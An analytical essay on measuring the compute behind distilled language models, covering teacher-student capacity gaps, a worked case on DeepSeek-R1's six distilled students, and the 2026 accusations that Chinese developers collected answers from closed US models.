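The student's formula shows how a teacher can become too good. As the teacher improves, L_T falls, which helps the student, but g rises, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Eventually the rise in g hurts the student more than the fall in L_T helps. This depends on the teacher's ability relative to the student's, so long training can make a teacher too good, just as large size can.

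Busbridge and colleagues reproduced the effect with very small neural networks and a puzzle. Each network was given a row of eight digits, all 0, 1 or 2, and a pointer to one of them. If the pointer was on a 0, the answer was the pointer's position. Otherwise the network had to find another place in the row with the same digit, which is harder. A student of moderate size did better as its teacher got larger, up to a point, and then did worse. It also did worse when a teacher of fixed size was trained for too long.

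For a simpler type of model, they proved that this happens because the teacher has a limited capacity to divide among the patterns in the data. A strong teacher uses some of that capacity on patterns the student can't represent, which leaves a weaker signal for the patterns the student can represent.

A teacher can also be too weak to help. In one set of runs, all students trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Every teacher improved the student with 198 million parameters, but only teachers trained with 10²¹ FLOP improved the student with 1.82 billion. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training that larger student took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the teachers that helped it used roughly two and a half times as much compute.

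The capacity gap strengthens the earlier objection to cumulative counts, because if two students differ only in their teachers, the one whose teacher took ten times more compute may well be the worse model.

Students larger than their teachers were a small exception to the rule that a student can't pass its teacher. Given enough compute, they sometimes reached a lower loss than their teachers. With still more distillation data, they copied the teacher more exactly, and their loss rose back towards its level. This happened only with the weaker teachers, those with up to 2.72 billion parameters.

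### Spreading the teacher over many students

Reusing a teacher can change the comparison, because when N students share it, each accounts for only 1/N of its compute. Lambert and Luccioni's electricity measurements, presented at ICML in 2026, show how much reuse this takes. They further trained students with 1 and 13 billion parameters on either existing answers or the teacher's answers, as they did with the 7-billion-parameter student described earlier. Each student's score is the average fraction of the teacher's test results that it retained.

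| Student's parameters | Existing answers: energy and score | Teacher's answers: energy and score | Students needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.0 kWh, 69% | 16.7 kWh, 71% | 11 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 kWh, 90% | 28.3 kWh, 79% | 6 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 kWh, 99% | 40.7 kWh, 85% | 2 to 3 |

The energy figures count all 10.6 kWh used to generate the answers against a single student. Larger students offset that energy sooner because each one saves more in training, while generating the answers takes the same amount of energy. Distilled students saved energy because training ended when a student stopped improving, and they reached that point in fewer steps.

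When Lambert and Luccioni instead trained students on the teacher's probabilities, storing those probabilities took 11 kWh, and the break-even numbers were similar, at about 10, 5 to 6, and 4.

The distilled students were about as good as the ordinary ones only at 1 billion parameters, where it takes 11 distilled students to save as much compute as the teacher used. At 7 billion parameters, the distilled student scored 79%, between the ordinary students with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so a smaller model trained without this teacher could probably have matched it. In this case, the replacement count would be lower than the own-run count.

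The "ordinary" students also learned partly from another model, though. Two of the three sets of existing answers, for mathematics and programming, consist of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which is much stronger than the 32-billion-parameter teacher. This may be why those students did so well.

Lambert and Luccioni left out the energy used to train the teacher. A project at EPFL, ETH Zürich and other institutions published enough information to include it. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) distilled the open model Apertus-8B into students of about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They ran the teacher once over 1.7 trillion tokens, saved its 256 highest probabilities for each token, and used the saved data, about 1.5 petabytes, to train all three students.

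Training the teacher, Apertus-8B, took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Scoring the text took 1.4 × 10²², and training the three students took 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0 × 10²². Together, the scoring and the students took about 12% as much compute as training the teacher. Panferov and colleagues compared their students with small models that other developers had trained separately. The closest match for their largest student was SmolLM3-3B, which took 9.9 × 10²² FLOP to pretrain and averaged 60.9 on six tests, against 61.5 for the student.

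| Count for the student with 4 billion parameters | FLOP | Months above own-run |
|---|---|---|
| Own-run | 2.0 × 10²² | 0 |
| Replacement, using SmolLM3-3B as a stand-in | 9.9 × 10²² | 12 |
| Shared equally among the three students | 1.5 × 10²³ | 15 |
| Cumulative | 4.0 × 10²³ | 22 |

The student looks five times as efficient as SmolLM3-3B by its own-run count but less efficient by its shared count. By Lambert and Luccioni's break-even formula, the project, including the teacher's training, must produce about five students of this size before it uses less compute than training each one separately. Five is a reasonable number for a family of models, and Apertus-8B is also useful in its own right.

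SmolLM3-3B and the Apertus student differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment. Panferov and colleagues also used only the most heavily filtered part of Apertus's data, which may account for some of the saving.

### What recent papers count

Many recent papers leave the teacher's training out of their compute figures. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) defines the compute for distillation as running the teacher plus training the student. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (November 2026), which studies how models work out which person or place a name refers to, counts the same two terms plus the compute for any text the student generates for itself. *SelFusion* (2026), a study of language models in which a model acts as its own teacher, does count the training of separate teachers in the methods it compares against,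 and finds that removing this stage roughly halves total compute.

The omission is easiest to see in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (October 2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues tested a way to prepare a teacher for this job. A teacher that solves problems well from the beginning may do badly when continuing a student's partial, possibly mistaken attempt. They therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train a 4-billion-parameter teacher to finish solutions the student had begun. The prepared teacher then taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student, taking over for short stretches when the student seemed to need correcting.

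The student averaged 47.65% on eight sets of mathematics problems after 16.42 GPU-hours of training. The best competing method averaged 45.35% after 18.75 GPU-hours. These hours exclude the time spent generating the student's unfinished solutions and the reinforcement learning that prepared the teacher, in which the teacher wrote eight attempts for each task over 128 rounds of training.

This is mostly fair for comparing the two methods, because the competing method's teacher also had 128 rounds of reinforcement learning and both figures omit a similar stage. But the 16.42 GPU-hours are only part of the compute used to raise this student from its initial 22.5% to 47.65%. The same student reached only 30.75% when trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and Ma and colleagues give no GPU-hours for that run, so we can't use it as a replacement count.

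Their experiments also show that using more compute to train a teacher may not improve its student. Conventional reinforcement learning raised the teacher's own score from 57.8% to 61.6%. Under standard on-policy distillation, the student of the improved teacher scored 39.4%, slightly below the 40.0% of the original teacher's student. The prepared teacher scored lower than the improved one, at 60.2%, but produced better students. They then reused it to teach a student with 0.6 billion parameters, which also did better than with any competing method. The compute used to prepare the teacher could therefore be shared between two students.

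*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closer to a general rule for this form of distillation. It varies teacher and student sizes and tests whether the fitted pattern predicts results at sizes left out of the fit. It measures how much ability transfers and how fast, but not how much ordinary training the teacher replaces.

### From small students to frontier models

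Busbridge and colleagues fitted their formulas to training runs far smaller than those at the frontier. They systematically varied the student's size at budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP, about one twenty-thousandth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and did a few extra runs at 3 × 10²¹. Their results for budgets around 10²⁵ are extrapolated from the formulas.

The experiments also measure quality narrowly. A student's loss closely tracked its results on simple English tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, most of the models scored close to chance, which the authors attribute to training on C4. The experiments therefore reveal almost nothing about reasoning, the ability developers most often want from a strong teacher. Guigon and colleagues also used C4 and tested only loss and simple multiple-choice or word-prediction tasks.

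Busbridge and colleagues gave students the teacher's full probabilities, which outsiders can't get from a closed model. They expect their broad findings to hold for students that learn from written answers instead, but they didn't test this. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these scaling results concern pretraining on existing text.

Perhaps the most important difference is that teacher and student in the Apple experiments learned from the same kind of web text, so the student could have learned everything the teacher passed on from its own data, given enough compute. A closed model's answers may reflect private data, human feedback and long reinforcement learning, which an open developer can't get from more web text. The saving from such a teacher could therefore be much larger than 1.5 to 2 times, and much larger on some tests than on others,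 since the student learns only what the chosen answers demonstrate.

Measuring the compute saving directly would require training ordinary models, on data that no strong model had helped to write, at several levels of compute until one matched the student. A few such runs at the scale of recent open models would cost tens of millions of dollars, based on the earlier estimate of roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer would end up with models no better than the one it already had.

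## A worked case: the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models trained on text from the same project. This family is a good test of the counting methods because an outsider can estimate nearly every item. DeepSeek published the weights of the teacher and all six students. The longer version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), prepared for the journal Nature, also describes the training data and lists the GPU hours. Erben and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or its use of compute.

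Four of the students started from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and have 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two started from Meta's Llama models and have 8 and 70 billion.

### How DeepSeek made the students

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 37 billion active parameters, which DeepSeek improved through several rounds of reinforcement learning. Partway through, DeepSeek had the current version answer a large set of questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, several times each, and kept only the correct answers. It checked most answers with simple rules and used V3, the chat model it had built on the same base, to compare the rest with reference answers. It also threw out answers that mixed languages or were hard to read.

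About 600,000 answers remained, each with its full reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, general questions and similar tasks, mostly reused from V3's training data, and had V3 write out reasoning for some of them. The final set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Mathematics and programming accounted for 92% of the tokens.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned each base model on the whole set, continuing its training on this narrower data. Each student went through the set two or three times, learning to predict the next token as in pretraining. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected this would have improved them substantially.

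So an intermediate version of R1 wrote most of the students' training data, and the finished model wrote none of it. The intermediate version was a little weaker. It solved 74.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, against 79.8% for the finished model. As a step towards the finished R1, DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3-Base on the same 800,000 examples. The result was in effect a seventh student, which is useful for comparison because it had the same training data as the others but a different base model.

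Epoch AI states in a footnote that the students learned from R1's full probabilities. That appears to be a mistake, since the paper describes only fine-tuning on finished examples. Matching probabilities would also have been awkward because the models divide text into different tokens. DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Qwen's has 151,643. Whether students learn from text or from probabilities matters for estimates of lag, because text is usually all that an outsider can get from a closed model. The R1 students show what a developer can gain from text alone if the text includes the reasoning.

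### The compute behind R1

DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, so each GPU hour delivered about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU hours.

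Turning V3-Base into R1 took 147,000 hours:

- 101,000 hours to train R1-Zero, an early version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone
- 5,000 hours to create the fine-tuning data
- 41,000 hours to train R1 itself

At V3's pretraining rate, these hours total about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which rounds to Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10²⁴. The reasoning stage took only 5% of the hours, so Erben and colleagues' estimate that it took about 20% of R1's compute looks too high. The true share may be below 5%. If every answer R1-Zero wrote during training had reached the maximum length, generating those answers and training on them would have taken about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of pretraining.

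Generating the students' training data took less than 0.2% as much compute as training R1. The 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept required about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The answers it discarded add to that, but the 5,000 hours limit the total to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP at V3's pretraining rate. The real total was probably well below that limit, since chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

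### The compute behind each student

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the pretraining dataset's size as 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on all of it, pretraining took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as R1 took.

The two smallest Qwen students started from Qwen2.5-Math. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes it as a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba pretrained further on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics. Including those tokens, pretraining the base model of the 1.5-billion-parameter student took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

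Fine-tuning added almost no compute. Each pass over the data took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the smallest. Two or three passes came to roughly 0.06% of pretraining compute for every Qwen student. A marginal count would therefore place each Qwen student about 55 months of frontier growth below its own-run count.

If Meta trained the Llama students' base models on the same 15.6 trillion tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, the 70-billion-parameter base took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.6 times as much as R1. It would have taken more than R1 on anything above 9.5 trillion tokens, so the teacher probably took less compute than this student's base. This is because V3's mixture-of-experts design activates only about half as many parameters per token.

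To turn these figures into a lag, we compare them with a closed model, OpenAI's o1, because it was the first reasoning model and R1 roughly matched it in mathematics. Epoch AI's speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table uses 5-fold yearly growth and Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1.

| Model | Own-run count (FLOP) | Cumulative count (FLOP) | Months behind o1, own-run | Months behind o1, cumulative |
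|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 40.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 7.5 × 10²³ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 29.7 | 15.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 8.0 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 29.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 24.4 | 14.8 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 13.5 | 9.9 |
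| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 17.2 | 17.2 |

The lag estimates are only as accurate as the guess for o1's compute, but the number of months that counting the teacher removes doesn't depend on that guess. Counting the teacher roughly doubles the compute of the 32-billion-parameter student and shortens its lag by about 6 months. For the smallest student, it multiplies the compute by 24 and shortens the lag by about 24 months. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead, the lags shorten by 6 and 26 months.

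The figures for the small students are also the least certain. If the smallest base model was trained on only half of the 18 trillion tokens, the gap between its two counts would grow by another five months.

A shared count, which divides R1's compute equally among the six released students, falls in between. It gives each student 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which adds 12 months to the smallest student and little more than one month to the 32-billion-parameter one. But dividing by six is arbitrary, because other developers have also trained models on R1's answers, including some of the "ordinary" students in Lambert and Luccioni's energy experiments, and DeepSeek serves R1 to its own users.

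### Scores beside the counts

DeepSeek tested the models on AIME 2024, on 500 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, on GPQA Diamond, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. The last three rows of the table show other models DeepSeek trained for the project: V3-Base fine-tuned on the students' data, and two models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without text from a teacher.

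| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
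| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| V3-Base fine-tuned on the same data | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| R1-Zero (V3-Base, no teacher's text) | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (no teacher's text) | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The cumulative count works poorly for this family. It puts the smallest student 16.9 months behind o1 and R1 17.2 months behind, so the weakest model appears slightly closer to the frontier than its teacher. Across the four Qwen students, the cumulative count varies by a factor of only 1.8, while AIME scores range from 29% to 73%. Each student's total includes all of R1's compute, but a small student can't use most of it.

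The own-run count tracks scores better, at least among models with the same teacher. Each Qwen student with a higher own-run count than the last also has a higher score. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and the 8-billion-parameter Llama student have nearly equal own-run counts and very similar scores, even though different companies pretrained their bases.

In other cases, the student with more compute was not better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student took about twice as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student and was no better overall. V3-Base took slightly less pretraining compute than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, but after fine-tuning on the same examples it scored 5 points higher on AIME, 9 higher on GPQA Diamond and 7 higher on LiveCodeBench. Some base models are better for their compute and perform better after the same fine-tuning.

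### What the students would have needed without R1

Epoch AI compared the students with other models by pretraining compute, which in effect counts only each model's own training run. It interpreted the results as showing that the students needed several times less compute on GPQA Diamond and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH.

DeepSeek's published scores support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Alibaba's largest open-weight Qwen2.5 model, took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. It scored 49.0% on GPQA Diamond and 80.0% on MATH. The 7-billion-parameter student matched it on GPQA Diamond with a tenth of the compute, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student beat it on MATH with about a forty-fifth. The 1.5-billion-parameter student also beat Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 73.8% on MATH, with less than a two-hundredth of the compute.

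I wouldn't put much weight on the MATH figure, though.

Llama 3.1 405B took about five times as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and still scored lower, so ordinary pretraining compute is a poor predictor of scores on this test, and a replacement count needs a good one. The students also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which the older models don't, so some of the apparent saving in training compute comes from using more compute to answer each question. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, averaged 711 tokens in total.

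In a better comparison, DeepSeek trained the Qwen2.5-32B base by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, with no text from R1. The result, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, also reasons at length, but it scored only 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, against 72.6% and 57.2% for the student that started from the same base. The reinforcement learning took at most 4 × 10²² FLOP, assuming every answer ran to the maximum length. That is about 1% of the compute used to pretrain the base model, but up to 20 times the compute used to fine-tune the student.

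Qwen2.5-32B-Zero gives a rough replacement count for the smaller students:

- The 14-billion-parameter student beat it on all four tests with less than half the compute. Its replacement count is therefore more than 2.3 times its own-run count, or at least 6 months of frontier growth.
- The 7-billion-parameter student beat it on the two mathematics tests and lost on the other two. Its replacement count is more than 4.3 times its own-run count in mathematics, or 11 months, and less than that in science and programming. Its base had also seen the extra trillion tokens of mathematics, so R1 doesn't deserve all of the credit.
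- The 1.5-billion-parameter student lost on all four tests. Its replacement count is therefore below 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its cumulative count of 4.2 × 10²⁴ is too high.

These figures fit Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, but they assume that a developer without a teacher would have used Alibaba's recipe. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also had no text from a teacher, and it took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly the same as the 32-billion-parameter student. It beat that student on AIME, MATH and GPQA Diamond but did worse on LiveCodeBench. If the developer had used DeepSeek's recipe instead, the student's replacement count on the first three tests would be no higher than its own-run count, so the teacher would have saved no compute there.

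Both answers are reasonable, depending on the question. Alibaba's recipe is the right reference if the question is how much compute a developer using Alibaba's methods would have needed. DeepSeek's is the right one if the question is how much compute a model this good required in January 2025, when the more efficient design was already public.

The smallest students may have no replacement of the same size. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning alone did not meaningfully improve a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score, and the model tended to repeat itself as its answers grew longer. DeepSeek later had more success with Qwen2-Math-7B, an older Alibaba model, raising its AIME score to 22.3%. The 1.5-billion-parameter student still scored higher, at 28.9%.

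### The loop between V3 and R1

DeepSeek used V3 and R1 to help train each other, through several intermediate models. It built the V3 chat model by fine-tuning V3-Base, which was also R1's base, partly on reasoning data derived from an internal version of R1. That version's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek didn't use them directly. Instead, it trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming on a mixture of ordinary answers and R1's, then used those specialists to generate V3's final training data. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek used the finished V3 to tidy R1's early training examples, judge its answers and supply the general-purpose data.

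DeepSeek tested R1-based data by training an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, on it. The model scored 83.2% on MATH and 37.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 74.6% and 31.1% when trained on short reasoning. Its average answer on MATH was also twice as long.

Counting each training run once gives:

| Run | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| V3-Base, including training on longer texts | 2,783,000 |
| Everything that turned V3-Base into R1 | 147,000 |
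| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for V3 | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 |

V3's own training run took 2,788,000 GPU-hours. A cumulative count that includes all of the work on R1 is only 5% higher, and frontier training compute grows that much in less than half a month. Adding R1's full total to V3's would instead count V3-Base twice, which would double the compute and make V3's lag look five months shorter.

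Casper and colleagues complained in February 2025, before DeepSeek had published R1's cost, that V3's reported cost of under $6 million left out its teacher. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the 147,000 hours cost $294,000, which brings the total to $5.87 million. The omission was small in this case because the teacher and student shared a base model. Casper and colleagues would also count experiments and abandoned runs, which DeepSeek's figures for V3 exclude and which probably cost far more than R1's final training.

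### Teachers of the base models

The cumulative counts above stop at R1, but the Qwen base models also had teachers. Alibaba used two 72-billion-parameter models from its previous generation, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to write some of Qwen2.5's pretraining text. Pretraining a model of that size on Qwen2's 7 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1. Adding it once raises the gap between the own-run and cumulative counts from 24 to 28 months for the smallest student, and from 6 to 8 months for the 32-billion-parameter one. Alibaba also used Qwen2 models to score and filter its pretraining text, and it isn't obvious how any of the counts should include that compute.

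R1 has a similar problem. DeepSeek states that it pretrained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include model-written text. But it also found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. So R1-Zero, the best example of a strong model without a teacher, may have benefited from OpenAI's models.

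DeepSeek didn't identify the OpenAI models. If GPT-4 was one of them, a full cumulative count would add 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to R1 and to each of its students. The smallest student's total would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 150 times its own-run count, and the 32-billion-parameter student's to 2.8 × 10²⁵. The two students' compute would then differ by 13%, while their AIME scores differ by 44 percentage points.

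## Released open models whose teachers were closed

DeepSeek published almost everything an outsider needs to count the compute behind R1's students. No comparable record exists for the best open models of 2026. If they had teachers, many were probably closed models from US companies that keep their training compute secret. The companies that trained the students either dispute accusations of distillation or decline to comment. No outsider can retrain one of these models without its teacher to see what changes, so the evidence consists of accusations, a few research papers, test scores, and traces of the teachers in the students' output.

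### Accusations and replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) put the total at more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of this that year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting a further 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic said this was the largest such campaign against it that it knew of.

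Comparing these counts with training data requires converting exchanges to tokens. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, guessed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The last column below uses his guess.

| Company accused | Exchanges Anthropic alleges | Implied tokens |
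|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

The White House took up the accusation in April with a memorandum on distillation. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named these four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. CyberScoop quoted their central claim, that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. They judged that the campaigns ran "likely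 with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them.

China rejected the claims the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A Chinese embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Chinese officials had taken a milder line in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to a US official quoted in a Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The US official said they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

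In the same investigation, a US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Anthropic is in a good position to count the exchanges, because they passed through its own servers. Its claim that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted is much harder to support. Server logs don't measure how much a model gained from the exchanges, and Anthropic gave no estimate. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, since it supports export controls on chips and argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. The Chinese companies have an equally obvious interest in downplaying the matter.

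Some distillation from closed models is documented in papers by the researchers who did it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

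### What the exchanges add to each count

Even the largest alleged campaign would barely change a count of only the compute in a developer's own training runs. Suppose Alibaba trained a model with 37 billion active parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, on all 720 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, one pass would take 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 5% of the compute used to pretrain V3. Frontier training compute grows by 5% in less than half a month.

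The cumulative count has the opposite problem, as the Shanghai experiment illustrates. Pretraining Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts it 12 months behind o1 if Epoch AI's speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1 is right. After the model was trained further on about 5,000 answers, adding o1's compute would put it about one month ahead of o1.

The US agencies rightly objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out data acquired by distillation, but the price of that data also appears small. At the illustrative $10 per million tokens used earlier, the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would cost less than $40,000. The agencies also date DeepSeek's campaigns to "late 2024", and DeepSeek released V3 that December, so the answers had little time to reach V3's training. The large omission is the compute used to train the teachers, which can't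 be worked out from the price of their answers.

### Epoch AI's several-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of the effect, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is a weak guess that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Epoch AI started with models distilled from R1 but distrusted the result because the saving was much larger on MATH than on GPQA, which suggested that it depended too much on the test. So it looked for models that kept about 95% of a stronger or costlier model's performance across a broad range of tests, and found two.

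Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2 with closed teachers, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. A sixfold saving equals 13 months of growth at the current rate.

Training on fewer tokens doesn't necessarily take less compute overall, however. Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, writes that the team used millions of GPU hours to make synthetic data for Olmo 3. DeepSeek used 2.7 million GPU hours, on different chips, for all of V3's pretraining. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a GPU performs fewer FLOP per hour when generating text than when training, but the compute for making the data clearly wasn't trivial. An analyst who included it would find a saving of less than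 sixfold.

The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI concedes that this presentation of the evidence is optimistic, because the mini models do noticeably worse on other tests, especially tests of factual recall.

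Two further steps in the mini-model argument are shaky. A model's speed depends on the hardware and on how the company serves it, as well as on its size. And a model with a fifth of the parameters takes a fifth of the training compute only if it trains on the same number of tokens, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Even if the saving is real, outsiders may not get it. OpenAI can train on its teacher's full probabilities and on reasoning that customers never see, whereas Moonshot or MiniMax would have had to train on a closed teacher's text output.

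Epoch AI's upper limit of ten is also a judgement. It reasons that small students lose too much capability, and would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The R1 students clearly get worse as they get smaller. Epoch AI accepts, though, that the compute saving could be far more than tenfold for a narrow set of skills.

### The argument from reinforcement learning

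Nathan Lambert has been a persistent critic of the view that distillation explains Chinese progress, although his own position has changed. On 17 February 2026, he wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that constant distillation from the strongest closed models probably explained much of the open models' ability to keep up, and that he expected it to matter less in future. Days later, responding to Anthropic's accusation, he wouldn't call it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, the stage after pretraining, and added that its effect would not be easy to measure as a time gap.

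His reason is that the strongest current models need large-scale reinforcement learning, and the attempts it rewards have to come from the model in training. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, and a rival's answers can't replace them. By April, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), he was calling the focus on distillation a blind spot. He argued that the supply of environments, meaning tasks packaged with automatic checks, matters more. Leading US companies pay enormous sums for new ones, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

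If he is right, own-run counts should become more accurate, because the compute that a developer can't borrow appears in its own training run. Buying environments cheaply would still help open developers catch up, but those savings come from other companies' spending and involve no teacher's compute.

A researcher at Zyphra, an AI developer that also trains on other models' outputs, makes a similar case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Reinforcement learning can't begin until a model solves a task at least occasionally, and a teacher's worked answers get it to that point with little compute. Without them, a developer could have its own model make many attempts and train it on the best ones, which works but takes more compute. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that the teacher's answers aren't necessary. The researcher expects that cutting off access to US models would not greatly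 harm Chinese companies.

That argument doesn't include figures for the extra compute, which a replacement count needs. R1-Zero is also a less clear-cut example than it seems, because it was built on V3-Base, whose training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models.

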